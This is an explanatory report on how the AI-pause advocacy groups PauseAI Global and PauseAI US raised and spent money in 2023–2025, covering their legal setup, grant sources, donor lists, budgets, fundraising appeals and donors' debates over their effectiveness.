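# PauseAI Global and PauseAI US: fundraising appeals and finances, 2023–2025

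## What are PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, and how could each accept donations?

PauseAI is a protest movement that wants governments to agree internationally to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has spread through national groups. Two nonprofits, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, share this central demand but raise money independently. PauseAI Global's *About Us* defines the goal as a pause until developers can prove the technology safe and keep it under democratic control. PauseAI US (2024), in an appeal on the charitable funding platform Manifund, called for a treaty to pause frontier development, but expected most of its impact to come from making more moderate safety measures easier for politicians to support.

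Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI Global, the international organisation that grew out of this, organises its own protests and supports other activists by running the main website and online community, coordinating the national groups, and giving small grants and stipends to volunteers. PauseAI US is one of the national groups, which PauseAI says typically have their own strategy, website and legal entity.

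Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US and runs it as executive director. She is an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. PauseAI US mainly organises protests and lobbies. In late 2024 it had three full-time employees, including an organising director in Washington who met with congressional offices.

Michael Dickens, a donor then choosing between the two, wrote that he would rather have given to one merged organisation that could spend the money wherever it was most needed. Elmore replied for PauseAI US that the entities were separate partly because hers lobbied and had to follow US lobbying law closely. She also thought hers was better run. She said PauseAI Global had no full-time employees and that Meindertsma ran most of it alongside a for-profit company. He wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, while she wanted to hire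 staff to direct volunteers. Elmore acknowledged her bias, and her description is now out of date, as PauseAI lists a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and organising and communications directors.

The two organizations have one person in common, Meindertsma, who chairs the board of the Dutch foundation and sits on the board of PauseAI US. The simplest explanation is that his seat links the two groups, since he started the movement to which the American group belongs. They are still separate legal entities, each with its own bank account and its own accounts to file, and a gift to one does not fund the other unless someone makes a further grant.

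### From volunteers to registered charities

During 2023 neither organisation was a legal entity. PauseAI was a group of volunteers working in their free time, and Elmore was an individual organiser. In a post for the 2024 giving season, Elmore recalled that she could quit her previous job because individual donors had given her sums of roughly $400 to $10,000. These donors came from Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to charity, and did not need a tax deduction. She also received a Lightspeed grant in her own name. Such funding can support one campaigner for a while, but foundations usually want to give to a charity.

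PauseAI Global became Stichting PauseAI on 13 February 2024. A *stichting* is a Dutch foundation with a board but no members or shareholders. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives the same date for its ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for bodies that serve the public interest. ANBI status exempts donations from tax and lets donors deduct them. To qualify, the foundation must have no profit motive, use its money for its stated goal and publish information about itself. The tax office seems to have backdated the status, because an earlier version of the page listed it as "in progress". The three board members (Meindertsma, the treasurer Michiel van den Ingh and the secretary Otto Barten) take no pay, though the foundation can hire other people.

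From then on, PauseAI Global could take donations directly. Donors can give by bank transfer, which PauseAI thinks is probably the cheapest route, by PayPal, or through its merchandise shop, where card processing costs 2.9% or 3.9% plus 30 cents. ANBI status is of little use to American donors, since US taxpayers can generally deduct only gifts to American charities.

Elmore incorporated PauseAI US in 2024 and sought two tax statuses, 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4), which are named after paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts and foundations can fund it freely, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, in practice often an advocacy group, and has a harder time getting foundation money. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and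 it may have to tell them so when it asks for money, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

In exchange, the advocacy body gains political freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), a charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. A group that wants both deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby heavily therefore has good reason to set up both. Elmore applied for charity status for PauseAI US, with an "h election", which ties a charity's lobbying limit to its spending. She also applied for 501(c)(4) status for a second body, PauseAI US Action Fund. She warned that the whole process could take more than a year and a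 half.

PauseAI US has been tax-exempt since October 2024, but Elmore was still describing the process as incomplete in her posts during the Donation Election, which opened on 18 November. Presumably she learned of the decision late or was referring to the second application. Either way, PauseAI US had no charity status of its own that it could use when raising money that autumn, so it relied on another organization's.

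### Borrowing a charity's status

A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives donations on behalf of a group that does not yet have its own tax exemption. PauseAI US's sponsor was Manifund, whose legal entity is a charity called Manifold for Charity. Once the two had signed an agreement, a donation to support PauseAI US was legally a gift to Manifold for Charity, so American donors could deduct it. Manifund charged a 5% fee, so PauseAI US could use $950 of a $1,000 gift.

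Neel Nanda, another Manifund user, asked on the appeal's page whether everyone raising money there paid the 5% fee. Austin Chen of Manifund answered that they did not. PauseAI US paid the fee under its sponsorship agreement, which covered all donations to it, including any made through other websites. Other projects on Manifund paid nothing.

Elmore accepted the cost because a sponsor allowed her to begin applying to foundations, which she had not been able to do as an individual. Once PauseAI US had its own status, it closed the Manifund page, explaining that it no longer needed a sponsor and would save on fees by raising money elsewhere.

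Sponsorship also means that public filings can show donations from many individuals as a single grant from one institution. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from tax returns, lists only one funder for the organisation, Manifold for Charity, with one grant of $100,000 in 2024. The grant's stated purpose, "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2", matches the period of the appeal on Manifund, where the money came from individual donors.

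### Where the money could come from

Besides private donors, three grant channels and one online vote come up repeatedly in the history of both organisations. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and a founding engineer of Skype, was the main funder of all three channels.

In 2023, the suitable grant program was Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) listed Tallinn as the primary funder and gave a budget of $5 million. Individuals and projects with no charitable sponsor could apply, using a form meant to take an hour or two. About five evaluators judged the applications. Applicants could expect an answer within 60 days, or within 14 if they asked for a faster track.

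The Lightspeed programme recommended $9.62 million in awards, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published them alongside its own and confirmed that Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes. The list has separate entries for "PauseAI" and "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", so funders already distinguished the two efforts before either had a legal entity.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the older programme, and Habryka described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of it. In SFF's main round, appointed recommenders specify how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Software turns these judgements into proposed grants, the recommenders argue and revise, and the funder decides how far to defer to each recommender. An applicant does not need majority support, and SFF says the system generally favours projects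 that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, was a second funder in the late 2023 round. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports twelve recommenders and total recommendations of about $19.9 million, above SFF's estimate of $5–15 million.

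The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) said that, for the first time, applicants to that round needed a speculation grant, a quick award that a single person can approve, before the recommenders were obliged to look at them. By early 2025, the roughly 40 "Speculators" who could approve these grants had a combined budget of about $20 million, all from Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025).

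Any speculation grant an organisation has already received is deducted from the amount the main round later recommends. An organisation that received $50,000 and then gets a recommendation of $80,000 is given another $30,000. If the recommendation is no larger than the speculation grant, the organisation keeps the grant but receives nothing more. The same applies to an organisation that gets a recommendation of zero, as PauseAI US did in 2024.

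Speculators' future budgets depend on how the recommenders value their grants, although the money isn't their own. In SFF's worked example, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 awards $50,000. The recommenders later value that grant at $33,000. Tallinn's settlement budget is three times that value, so $99,000 goes back into the Speculator's budget, raising it to $249,000. Had the recommenders seen no value in the grant, the budget would have stayed at $150,000. A speculation grant is real support, but it rests on one person's prediction of what the recommenders will think months later. An organisation that plans its year around their agreement is relying on the same prediction.

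These channels all depended on Tallinn's money and would have shrunk or closed together if he had stopped giving. Their funding decisions were more independent. Habryka said that none of the Lightspeed evaluators took part in the SFF rounds immediately before or after, so an award from one and a refusal from the other can reflect a difference of opinion.

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, holds a Marginal Funding Week each giving season, in which organisations explain what they would do with extra money. A Donation Election follows, in which users pay into a common fund and vote on who should get it. The Centre for Effective Altruism matched the first $5,000 in 2024, as promised in the *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024). A US charity legally held the fund, according to Effective Ventures' *EA Forum Donation Election Fund 2024* (2024).

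Voters rank as many candidates as they like. Under the rules in *Donation Election How to Vote*, each vote first goes to the voter's top choice. The candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and those votes move to each voter's next preference. This repeats until three candidates remain. Only those three receive money, in proportion to their final votes. For example, if they finish with 300, 200 and 100 votes, they receive a half, a third and a sixth of the fund.

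The 2024 Donation Election involved modest sums. Tremlett (2024), in *2024 Donation Election Results*, reported 485 voters and payments that add up to about $25,600, with PauseAI US among the runners-up. Organisations may gain more from the exposure than from the prize. The *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025) estimated that organisations had raised $130,000 to $150,000 by posting on the Forum in the previous season.

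Candidates in the donation election had to be American or British charities, or have a fiscal sponsor that was one, because Effective Ventures had to pass the money on. PauseAI US could enter in 2024 with Manifund as its fiscal sponsor. As a Dutch charity, Stichting PauseAI could not have entered on its own in 2024 or 2025, but it was free to post an appeal in Marginal Funding Week.

### The periods that the public records cover

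PauseAI US did not exist when the American campaign began in 2023, so its Form 990s, the public annual returns that US tax-exempt organisations file, do not cover that year. Its accounts also exclude the gifts that Elmore lived on as an individual organiser. The best evidence for 2023 is what funders published about their own grants.

The Dutch foundation's first accounting period runs from 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, nearly 23 months. PauseAI committed to publishing an annual report within six months of the period's end, by the end of June 2026. A single report on the whole period does not have to separate 2024 from 2025, and it leaves out the volunteer network's first nine months. The main source for those months and for donors' names is the list that PauseAI Global publishes on its website.

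## Who funded PauseAI Global, and what did the money pay for?

PauseAI Global had received €715,000 since 2023, according to its donor list, last updated on 2 December 2025. Most of this came from a single grant of €422,961 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2025. For PauseAI's first two years, nearly everyone who worked on it was a volunteer.

| Donor | Amount | Share of listed gifts |
|---|---|---|
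| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 58.9% |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13.2% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 11.6% |
| Lightspeed Grants, through Greg Colbourn | €27,528 | 3.8% |
| Lightspeed Grants, directly | €18,410 | 2.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,463 | 1.3% |
| All other listed donors | €61,815 | 8.6% |

The listed gifts add up to €718,177, about €3,000 more than the stated total. The sum should be lower than the total, because PauseAI describes the page as a list of its largest donors, which would leave out small gifts. Perhaps somebody added a gift without updating the total. The difference is under half a percent, so it hardly affects the shares.

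Greg Colbourn and Conjointly, a market research company, together gave €178,000, or 60% of the funding that did not come from FLI. Colbourn, the largest individual donor, founded the EA Hotel, a charity that houses people working on effective altruist projects. Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both financed mainly by Tallinn, supplied under 8% of total funding. Part of the Lightspeed money came "through Greg Colbourn". PauseAI was not yet a legal entity in 2023, so he may have only held the money for it.

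Excluding FLI's grant, the listed gifts total about €295,000. PauseAI announced that grant in September 2025, 28 months after its first protest. If all the other gifts had arrived by then, it had raised an average of about €10,500 a month. By that point, the movement had chapters in 13 countries.

### Paying volunteers

In 2024 Meindertsma appealed on Manifund for money to pay local organisers. The appeal, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, had a goal of 42,000, enough to give 20 organisers €2,100 each for a year. Dutch tax law lets volunteers receive that much a year tax-free. PauseAI expected about eight hours of work a week in return, so the stipend comes to roughly €5 an hour. Each organiser also had to host at least six events a year, three of them with a direct purpose, such as protesting, flyering or writing letters to politicians.

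The appeal acknowledged three possible problems. Organisers might work on the wrong things if PauseAI did not make its expectations clear, and they might lose their initiative if it controlled them too closely. Some might misrepresent AI risks and turn people against the cause if it controlled them too little.

Several donors explained their reasoning in the comments. Michael Dickens thought it was too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but he gave because he thought public advocacy was probably the best use of extra money against extinction risk and PauseAI was "the only game in town" for it. Michaël Trazzi gave a small amount and liked the price per volunteer, but he had noticed few protests in 2024 and doubted that any had drawn 100 people to one place. Lucie Philippon wanted PauseAI to grow but found the French chapter's messages click-baity and somewhat misleading, a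 concern similar to the last risk listed above.

Colbourn then gave $90,000 before fees, about twice the goal. He specified that this was general funding, so PauseAI could hire people with any money left over from the stipends. He said his gifts to PauseAI Global and PauseAI US totaled $180,000, and he called on others to give significant amounts. He had written that successful campaigns of this kind were pretty much the only way for humanity to survive the next five to ten years. When readers objected, he conceded that he had been too hyperbolic for the EA Forum, but he still gave the claim a probability of about 80%.

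At the time of the Manifund appeal, about 80% of PauseAI's funding came from individuals. The later donor list is consistent with that if one excludes FLI and assumes that Conjointly and the smaller donors count as individuals, since Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund then make up about 19% of the remaining funding.

PauseAI also paid volunteers for individual projects through MicroGrants, which it launched on Discord, the chat platform where its volunteers organise. It started with €10,000 of its Lightspeed money and €10,000 from Colbourn. (Colbourn's €10,000 and the Manifund gift probably make up nearly all of his €95,000.) Volunteers could describe a project on Discord, such as an event, a video, a survey or a policy draft, and get just under €1,000 for it, normally after finishing the work. PauseAI later reported having funded more than €40,000 of projects, over twice the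 initial €20,000 and equal to about a seventh of its listed income excluding FLI's grant.

The rules have become more formal since then. PauseAI now typically gives grants of up to €2,000 and usually pays in advance. The organising director and the chief executive decide who gets a grant. Recipients sign a letter setting out what they will deliver, and they must report within a month of finishing. Anyone who did not complete and report on a first project cannot get a second grant.

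After becoming a foundation, PauseAI still told donors that it could not afford to hire anyone full-time. It eventually had enough money for two contractors, who helped to put on its first conference, PauseCon, in London in 2025. Over 50 people came for a weekend of talks, panels and workshops on organising, and PauseAI offered accommodation to those who travelled. PauseAI's report on the event did not include its costs, but they should appear in the foundation's first annual report.

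### What PauseAI planned to do with more money

In an undated roadmap, PauseAI set out what it would do at four levels of funding. Each level includes everything in the ones above it.

| New funding | What it would add |
|---|---|
| None | An organising director, help for new local and national groups, protests, letter-writing workshops, alliances with other movements, more MicroGrants |
| €200,000 | A social media director, a video creator, a web designer, more advertising and MicroGrants |
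| €600,000 | Directors for campaigns, press and policy, with much larger budgets for advertising and MicroGrants |
| €1.2 million or more | More money for chapters and people to lead them, and a PR agency to run an international media campaign |

The roadmap probably dates from late 2024 or the first half of 2025. Its figures of more than 2,000 Discord members and 100 volunteers match those in the Manifund appeal. When it was written, PauseAI had around €90,000 in the bank, which would fit the months after Colbourn's gift. PauseAI was still planning to hire an organising director, a post it had filled by September 2025.

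Volunteers did almost all of PauseAI's work, so its running costs were very low. Even with no new money, it still expected to hire someone and keep organising protests, but that was no longer true within about a year.

### The Future of Life Institute's grant

When PauseAI announced FLI's support in September 2025, it advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. The announcement did not include the amount, so the figure of €422,961 comes from PauseAI Global's own donor list.

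FLI made many of its 2025 grants through calls for proposals, according to its *2025 Grants*. The call that best fits PauseAI, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, was for public outreach and grassroots organising. Applicants could expect between $100,000 and $500,000, with decisions planned for June 2025. One of the funded projects was meant to "normalize an international AI scaling moratorium", which plausibly describes PauseAI Global's work. PauseAI Global's €422,961 was worth roughly $495,000 at that summer's exchange rate of about $1.17 to the euro, which is close to the maximum if the money came from this programme.

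The programme's terms would also help to explain the shortage of money that followed. Projects could last up to three years, but FLI initially awarded and paid only the first year's money, and later payments depended on satisfactory progress. An organisation that received nearly $500,000 at once already had about as much as FLI expected to give any one project, and would have needed a new decision from FLI to get more.

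The *Financial Statements* of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for 2025 show $26.7 million in grants to charities, so its grant to PauseAI Global was under 2% of the total. FLI's income was even more concentrated than PauseAI Global's. A related foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, supplied 99% of it that year.

The grant fell between the roadmap's €200,000 and €600,000 levels, but PauseAI did not hire in the order it had planned. It advertised for a policy director, which it had planned for the €600,000 level, and for chapter leaders, for whom it had planned more money at €1.2 million. It did not advertise for the video creator or web designer, who were supposed to come first. This may be partly because FLI, in its call for proposals, strongly favoured those involving professional organisers and warned that requests for general support were unlikely to succeed. The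 policy job seems to have stayed empty or not lasted, because PauseAI Global was again looking for money to hire a policy director in mid-2026.

By then PauseAI Global had a paid executive team and several country organisers. It was also paying for all the staff and activities of its British chapter, PauseAI UK, and continued to do so until mid-2026. These cost around £100,000 a year, more than a quarter of FLI's grant.

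Much of PauseAI's most visible work came from this spending. PauseAI UK ran two conferences for PauseAI Global and arranged another in the European Parliament. Over 60 UK politicians signed its open letter calling on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments, and several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI UK helped to organise. In February 2026 PauseAI UK co-organised a march of around 300 people in London, three times the turnout Trazzi had hoped for. The march was a coalition event with groups focused on present-day harms from AI, so PauseAI's money and supporters account for only part of it.

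### The December 2025 campaign

Three months after announcing FLI's grant, PauseAI appealed to small donors again with a campaign called PauseAI's Little Helpers. It asked for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. This was the same stipend as in the Manifund appeal, divided into monthly payments. Any surplus would go to MicroGrants.

PauseAI awards these stipends for six months at a time, and recipients must meet a director every month to discuss their progress. The €175 covers travel and materials as well as the volunteer's time, and PauseAI cannot legally reimburse anything beyond it. US citizens and residents cannot apply, because PauseAI US manages its own volunteers.

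By January 2026 the campaign page showed €10,607.84 from 46 donations, an average of about €230. This was about half of PauseAI's €21,000 goal and would pay for five volunteers. Other donors had promised to match every gift until the campaign reached its goal, which would bring the total to €21,216. It is unclear whether the page's figure already included the matching money, but the doubled sum is so close to the goal that it suggests the figure did not and the campaign met its goal. PauseAI also asked large donors to use bank transfers, which the figure may not include.

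Even if the campaign met its goal, it raised only about 5% as much as FLI had given. Small donors could pay for stipends, but PauseAI Global would have needed many such campaigns to pay its new salaries.

### The 2026 appeal

In June 2026 PauseAI Global told potential donors that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, which would fund the executive team and two PauseCons a year. With about $1 million a year, it would hire two more regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising, and start building chapters in Asia. The fundraising director was meant to ensure that the organisation would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, it would have five regional organisers, run its first paid campaigns and give chapters roughly ten times as much support.

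PauseAI Global also told donors that it had achieved everything so far on a total budget of under $600,000 since 2023. That figure can't be its income, because the €715,000 on the donor list, which stops in December 2025, is worth around $800,000 at the exchange rates of the time.

The figure makes more sense as spending. In that case PauseAI Global would have had at least $200,000 left in June, enough to last until October at about $50,000 a month. That rate is twice the survival budget, but believable for an organisation that had recently hired a team and was still paying for its British chapter. The numbers match only roughly, because $600,000 is an upper limit and the donor list leaves out anything that arrived in 2026. "Budget" might also exclude some of the money that PauseAI Global passed on to chapters.

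One reader of the appeal objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding what PauseAI US had done, and that a brief note calling PauseAI US a separate entity was not enough. A staff member replied that the post had no room for the groups' shared history and promised a fuller account.

PauseAI Global was moving some of its costs to the chapters, which would have to raise their own money. PauseAI France already had its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI UK was in a weaker position, because PauseAI Global could fund it only until the end of June. In its appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months of money left at minimal spending and had raised around £13,000 in the previous two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, about three quarters of its previous annual costs. It was still active in the autumn,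 with a march planned for 21 November. PauseAI Global's website was also still running, but its published accounts and donor list stop too early to show whether it raised the $300,000.

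## What did PauseAI US ask for, who gave and who declined?

In 2023, before PauseAI US existed, Holly Elmore asked donors to pay for her own time. Her GoFundMe page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, had a goal of $10,000 for living costs, events, travel and supplies. She planned to hold letter-writing parties, remind people to call their senators and eventually organise demonstrations, but said she would have to work out the right methods as she went. The page shows $7,356 from 33 donors, an average of about $223. She was able to quit her job because of larger gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 each, most of which probably reached her some other way.

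Lightspeed Grants contributed far more than the GoFundMe page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", in tranches of $69,900 and $19,000. That is about one average salary in the budget PauseAI US published a year later, so the grant could have supported Elmore for roughly a year. Lightspeed recommended less for the volunteers who became PauseAI Global, with $20,000 for PauseAI and $30,000 for a "Colbourn AGI Moratorium". The $30,000 is probably the money PauseAI Global recorded as coming through Greg Colbourn.

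After Elmore set up PauseAI US in 2024, it received several speculation grants from SFF. She did not give the amounts, and they do not seem to be public. She had not needed to do much fundraising until that autumn.

### The November 2024 appeal

In mid-November, PauseAI US (2024) wrote on the EA Forum that it had received nothing from SFF's main round and would run out of money at the end of the year. Elmore wrote that the result had surprised her. Her surprise is understandable after several speculation grants, and SFF wasn't short of money that year. Since one enthusiastic recommender can be enough, getting nothing suggests that none of the twelve recommenders was excited enough about PauseAI US, or that Tallinn gave little weight to anyone who was.

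PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025. This follows from its annual budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Events | $7,500–$15,000 |
| Operations | about $24,000 |
| Total for a year | $291,500–$299,000 |
| Half a year | $145,750–$149,500 |

Salaries made up almost nine tenths of the budget and averaged about $87,000 for each of three employees. Elmore thought the operations figure might be too high, because 2024 had included many one-off startup costs.

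For this money, PauseAI US planned a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events by the middle of the year. The bigger planned change was in administration, where Lee Green, the new operations director, would improve legal compliance and build a website for recruiting volunteers so that Elmore could spend her time on strategy and fundraising. Its more speculative plans included a California ballot initiative to make AI developers strictly liable for harm, and offering itself as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies.

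Elmore said that if the appeal failed, PauseAI US could shrink to just her, earning enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. The organisation still owed her salary it had been unable to afford, along with pay from before its incorporation, and she was turning part of that debt into a donation. The budget did not include repaying the rest, so the group's financial position was somewhat worse than it appeared from the appeal's figures.

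Manifund's ledger for PauseAI US lists twelve gifts totaling exactly $100,000. Colbourn gave $90,000. The other eleven gifts totaled $10,000; the largest was $5,000 and the median was $400.

Colbourn gave one bitcoin. Austin Chen of Manifund helped him donate it without paying British capital gains tax, and Colbourn estimated that this let him give about 32% more. If he had sold the bitcoin first, he would have had about $68,000 to give.

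When it closed the appeal, PauseAI US said the $100,000 covered more than a third of its runway for 2025. That matches its budget, under which $100,000 would last about four months, or slightly less after Manifund's 5% fee. The ledger probably leaves out at least one large gift. Michael Dickens had announced that he would give PauseAI US $30,000, but no gift of that size appears there. Dickens (2025) wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that PauseAI US was the main place he had donated the year before, so he presumably paid by another route. If he gave the full amount, PauseAI US raised at least $130,000, fairly close to its goal.

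### The 2024 Donation Election

PauseAI US was also competing for votes on the EA Forum that month. Elmore thought its main rival was the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which she had supported herself. She argued that an established fund would not have to close or shrink back to one person if it lost, whereas a young organisation was still trying to become that stable. Many charitable funders also exclude political groups, so she thought small gifts would matter more to PauseAI US.

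| Candidate | First-choice votes | Votes ranking it anywhere | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | none |
| PauseAI US | 43 | 166 | none |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | none |

Tremlett names the Against Malaria Foundation as the last candidate eliminated and lists PauseAI US after it, which suggests that PauseAI US came fifth, two places short of a share of the fund. PauseAI US had more first-choice votes than two of the winners, but fewer voters ranked it at all, so it had fewer votes to gain as other candidates were eliminated.

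Some voters also strongly opposed PauseAI US. One reader found that ten of the 44 voters who ranked every candidate put it last. No other candidate had more than five last places, and an even spread would have given each of the 38 candidates about one. Another reader pointed out that people who rank 38 charities are hardly typical voters, but the main results also suggest strong support from a minority and limited support beyond it.

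The third-place prize of $7,844 would have funded PauseAI US for only about ten days. The attention was probably worth more. One donor on Manifund, Jason, increased his gift because PauseAI US was leading the candidates that worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Elmore later said that the campaign had brought in some separate donations but had taken a lot of her time.

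### Was SFF's refusal a reason not to give?

One reader of the appeal asked Elmore what SFF had told her and raised the problem of adverse selection. If the funders who have looked most closely at a group turn it down, the remaining donors may be those who know least about it. But the reader also warned that a community that defers to a few grantmakers could miss good opportunities. Elmore could not add much because SFF had not yet sent the feedback it had promised her.

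Other readers suspected a conflict of interest. Tallinn had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, which a pause would hold back. Elmore believed Tallinn let other people choose the grants because of these investments, and that those people might favour the industry more than they realised. Another commenter doubted that this was his reason.

Other grants linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) make the conflict of interest a weak explanation for its refusal in 2024. Tallinn had been the main funder behind Elmore's Lightspeed grant, and he financed the speculation grants. In its 2026 round, SFF recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for PauseAI Global. That is about five times what PauseAI Global said in June 2026 that it needed to survive for a year. PauseAI US is not among the 2026 recommendations, though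 it may not have applied. The 2024 refusal therefore looks more like a result of doubts about PauseAI US itself, or of that year's recommenders' preferences, than of opposition to pause campaigns in general. It was some evidence against the group, but the Speculators had judged PauseAI US more favourably a few months earlier.

### What would its lobbying add?

A prospective donor trusted PauseAI US to run protests but was less sure about its lobbying, since groups such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety already spoke to politicians. Felix De Simone, the organising director, replied that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices in Massachusetts and California during environmental campaigns, and that both states had passed the bills he worked on. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices since moving to Washington in August 2024, and he planned to reach more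 than 50 others over the next six months.

De Simone said many of these offices had never heard the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI, so PauseAI US could shape their first impression. He also said the other groups mostly worked on domestic regulation, while he argued for a treaty and against a race with China. Elmore added that a group with a simple, radical demand makes more moderate groups seem reasonable, an idea known as the radical flank effect.

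These are plausible reasons for having another lobbyist, but they come from the people seeking the money, and a count of meetings doesn't show whether anyone in Congress changed their mind. The law also limited how much PauseAI US could expand its lobbying. Elmore put the limit for a charity of its kind at roughly 20% of spending, or about $60,000 on the 2025 budget. That is less than the average salary at PauseAI US, although much of De Simone's work, such as running workshops and organising volunteers, may not have counted as lobbying.

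### Does public advocacy polarise the issue?

Another reader worried that campaigning in public would turn AI safety into a partisan fight, and asked what Donald Trump's election victory meant for the group. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was bipartisan and would keep protesting and lobbying whoever was in office. If it became harder to persuade people, she thought that was a reason to stay in politics. She said supporters with very different concerns, from extinction to deepfakes and actors' control over their digital likenesses, could all agree on a pause. Jason also liked this breadth, because the public understands job losses more easily than extinction. In her reply, Elmore makes a good case for a broad coalition but doesn't explain how PauseAI US would stop opponents from treating a pause as the other side's cause.

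Critics argued against PauseAI at more length in Eevee's (2024) thread, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* Marcus Abramovitch thought the protests were juvenile and made other safety advocates look less serious. He said protesters had called the heads of AI companies evil, but when challenged he conceded that he might have misremembered. In the video he cited, protesters called them reckless, which Ben West thought was tame for a protest chant.

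Matrice Jacobine feared that allies such as copyright lobbyists would pull the movement towards policies that did nothing to prevent extinction. Jacobine also objected to blockades of company offices, but these were a tactic of a different group, Stop AI. Elmore says she removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

Jacobine and Colbourn disagreed more fundamentally. Colbourn argued that no other industry would be allowed to impose even a 1% chance of killing everyone, so a pause should be an easy choice. Jacobine replied that in the other 99% of cases, alarmist slogans would discredit the people who gave the warning and leave the world less prepared if dangerous AI arrived later. Colbourn was happy to accept the damage to his reputation if everyone survived, but that doesn't fully answer Jacobine, who was worried about later warnings as well as the reputations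 of today's campaigners.

Matthew Barnett objected to the policy itself. He expected AI to bring large benefits and would not delay it by five years to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the reduction were about 10 points, he would seriously consider supporting PauseAI. A donor who shares his estimate of the risk has no reason to fund PauseAI US, however well it is run. But his argument does not help donors who already want a pause decide whether this organisation can bring one closer.

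### Michael Dickens and his critics

Dickens was one of those donors. In his 2024 review of 28 organisations, he concluded that technical research was unlikely to make AI safe in time and that policy work had a better chance. Hardly any AI safety money went to public advocacy, and institutional funders particularly disliked protests, so he thought an individual's gift would make more difference there. He didn't expect the protests to succeed, but he thought every other plan was worse.

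Dickens preferred PauseAI US to PauseAI Global mainly because most of the big AI companies are American. Elmore had made the same argument and told him that PauseAI US would grow better, though she recommended PauseAI Global to anyone who mainly wanted to support an online community. Dickens planned to give PauseAI US $30,000 and had already given PauseAI Global $5,000. Colbourn supported the two about equally.

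A commenter who ran the AI Safety and Governance Fund, another charity Dickens planned to fund, urged him to reconsider. The commenter thought donations to PauseAI US would do more harm than good and that even PauseAI Global would be a better choice. The commenter's main evidence was a February 2024 protest against OpenAI for "working with the Pentagon". According to the commenter, OpenAI was only helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Some protesters reportedly felt deceived when they learned this.

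Dickens had read an earlier argument between the commenter and Elmore, and thought both had handled it badly. He agreed that the protest's message was misleading and thought slightly less of PauseAI US because of it, but he did not think Elmore had meant to deceive anyone. A pattern of such mistakes would have worried him more. This seems a fair reading of one incident, but it does not resolve the commenter's broader concern that the group had no reliable way to catch its own errors.

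Another commenter argued more generally for caution. If the outcome depends on how much effort AI companies put into safety at a critical moment, the commenter said, activism that makes safety look like an enemy's ideology could do great damage, even if it wins some new laws. Dickens said this had made him less certain, but he thought the argument held only if the technical problem was fairly easy, progress was slow enough for companies to respond, and their leaders were open to persuasion.

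A year later Dickens planned to give PauseAI US $40,000. He had reviewed research on protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, though the best studies covered nationwide protests and he was less sure about small ones. He acknowledged that pause protests had not yet had any big visible effects. He had also come to think that PauseAI US's most important work might be its letter-writing campaigns, including one in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

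### Open Philanthropy

In her campaign for the 2024 election, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". She later said that the reasons it gave her in 2023 for not exploring a pause were nonsensical, and accused it of lying to her to serve Anthropic's interests.

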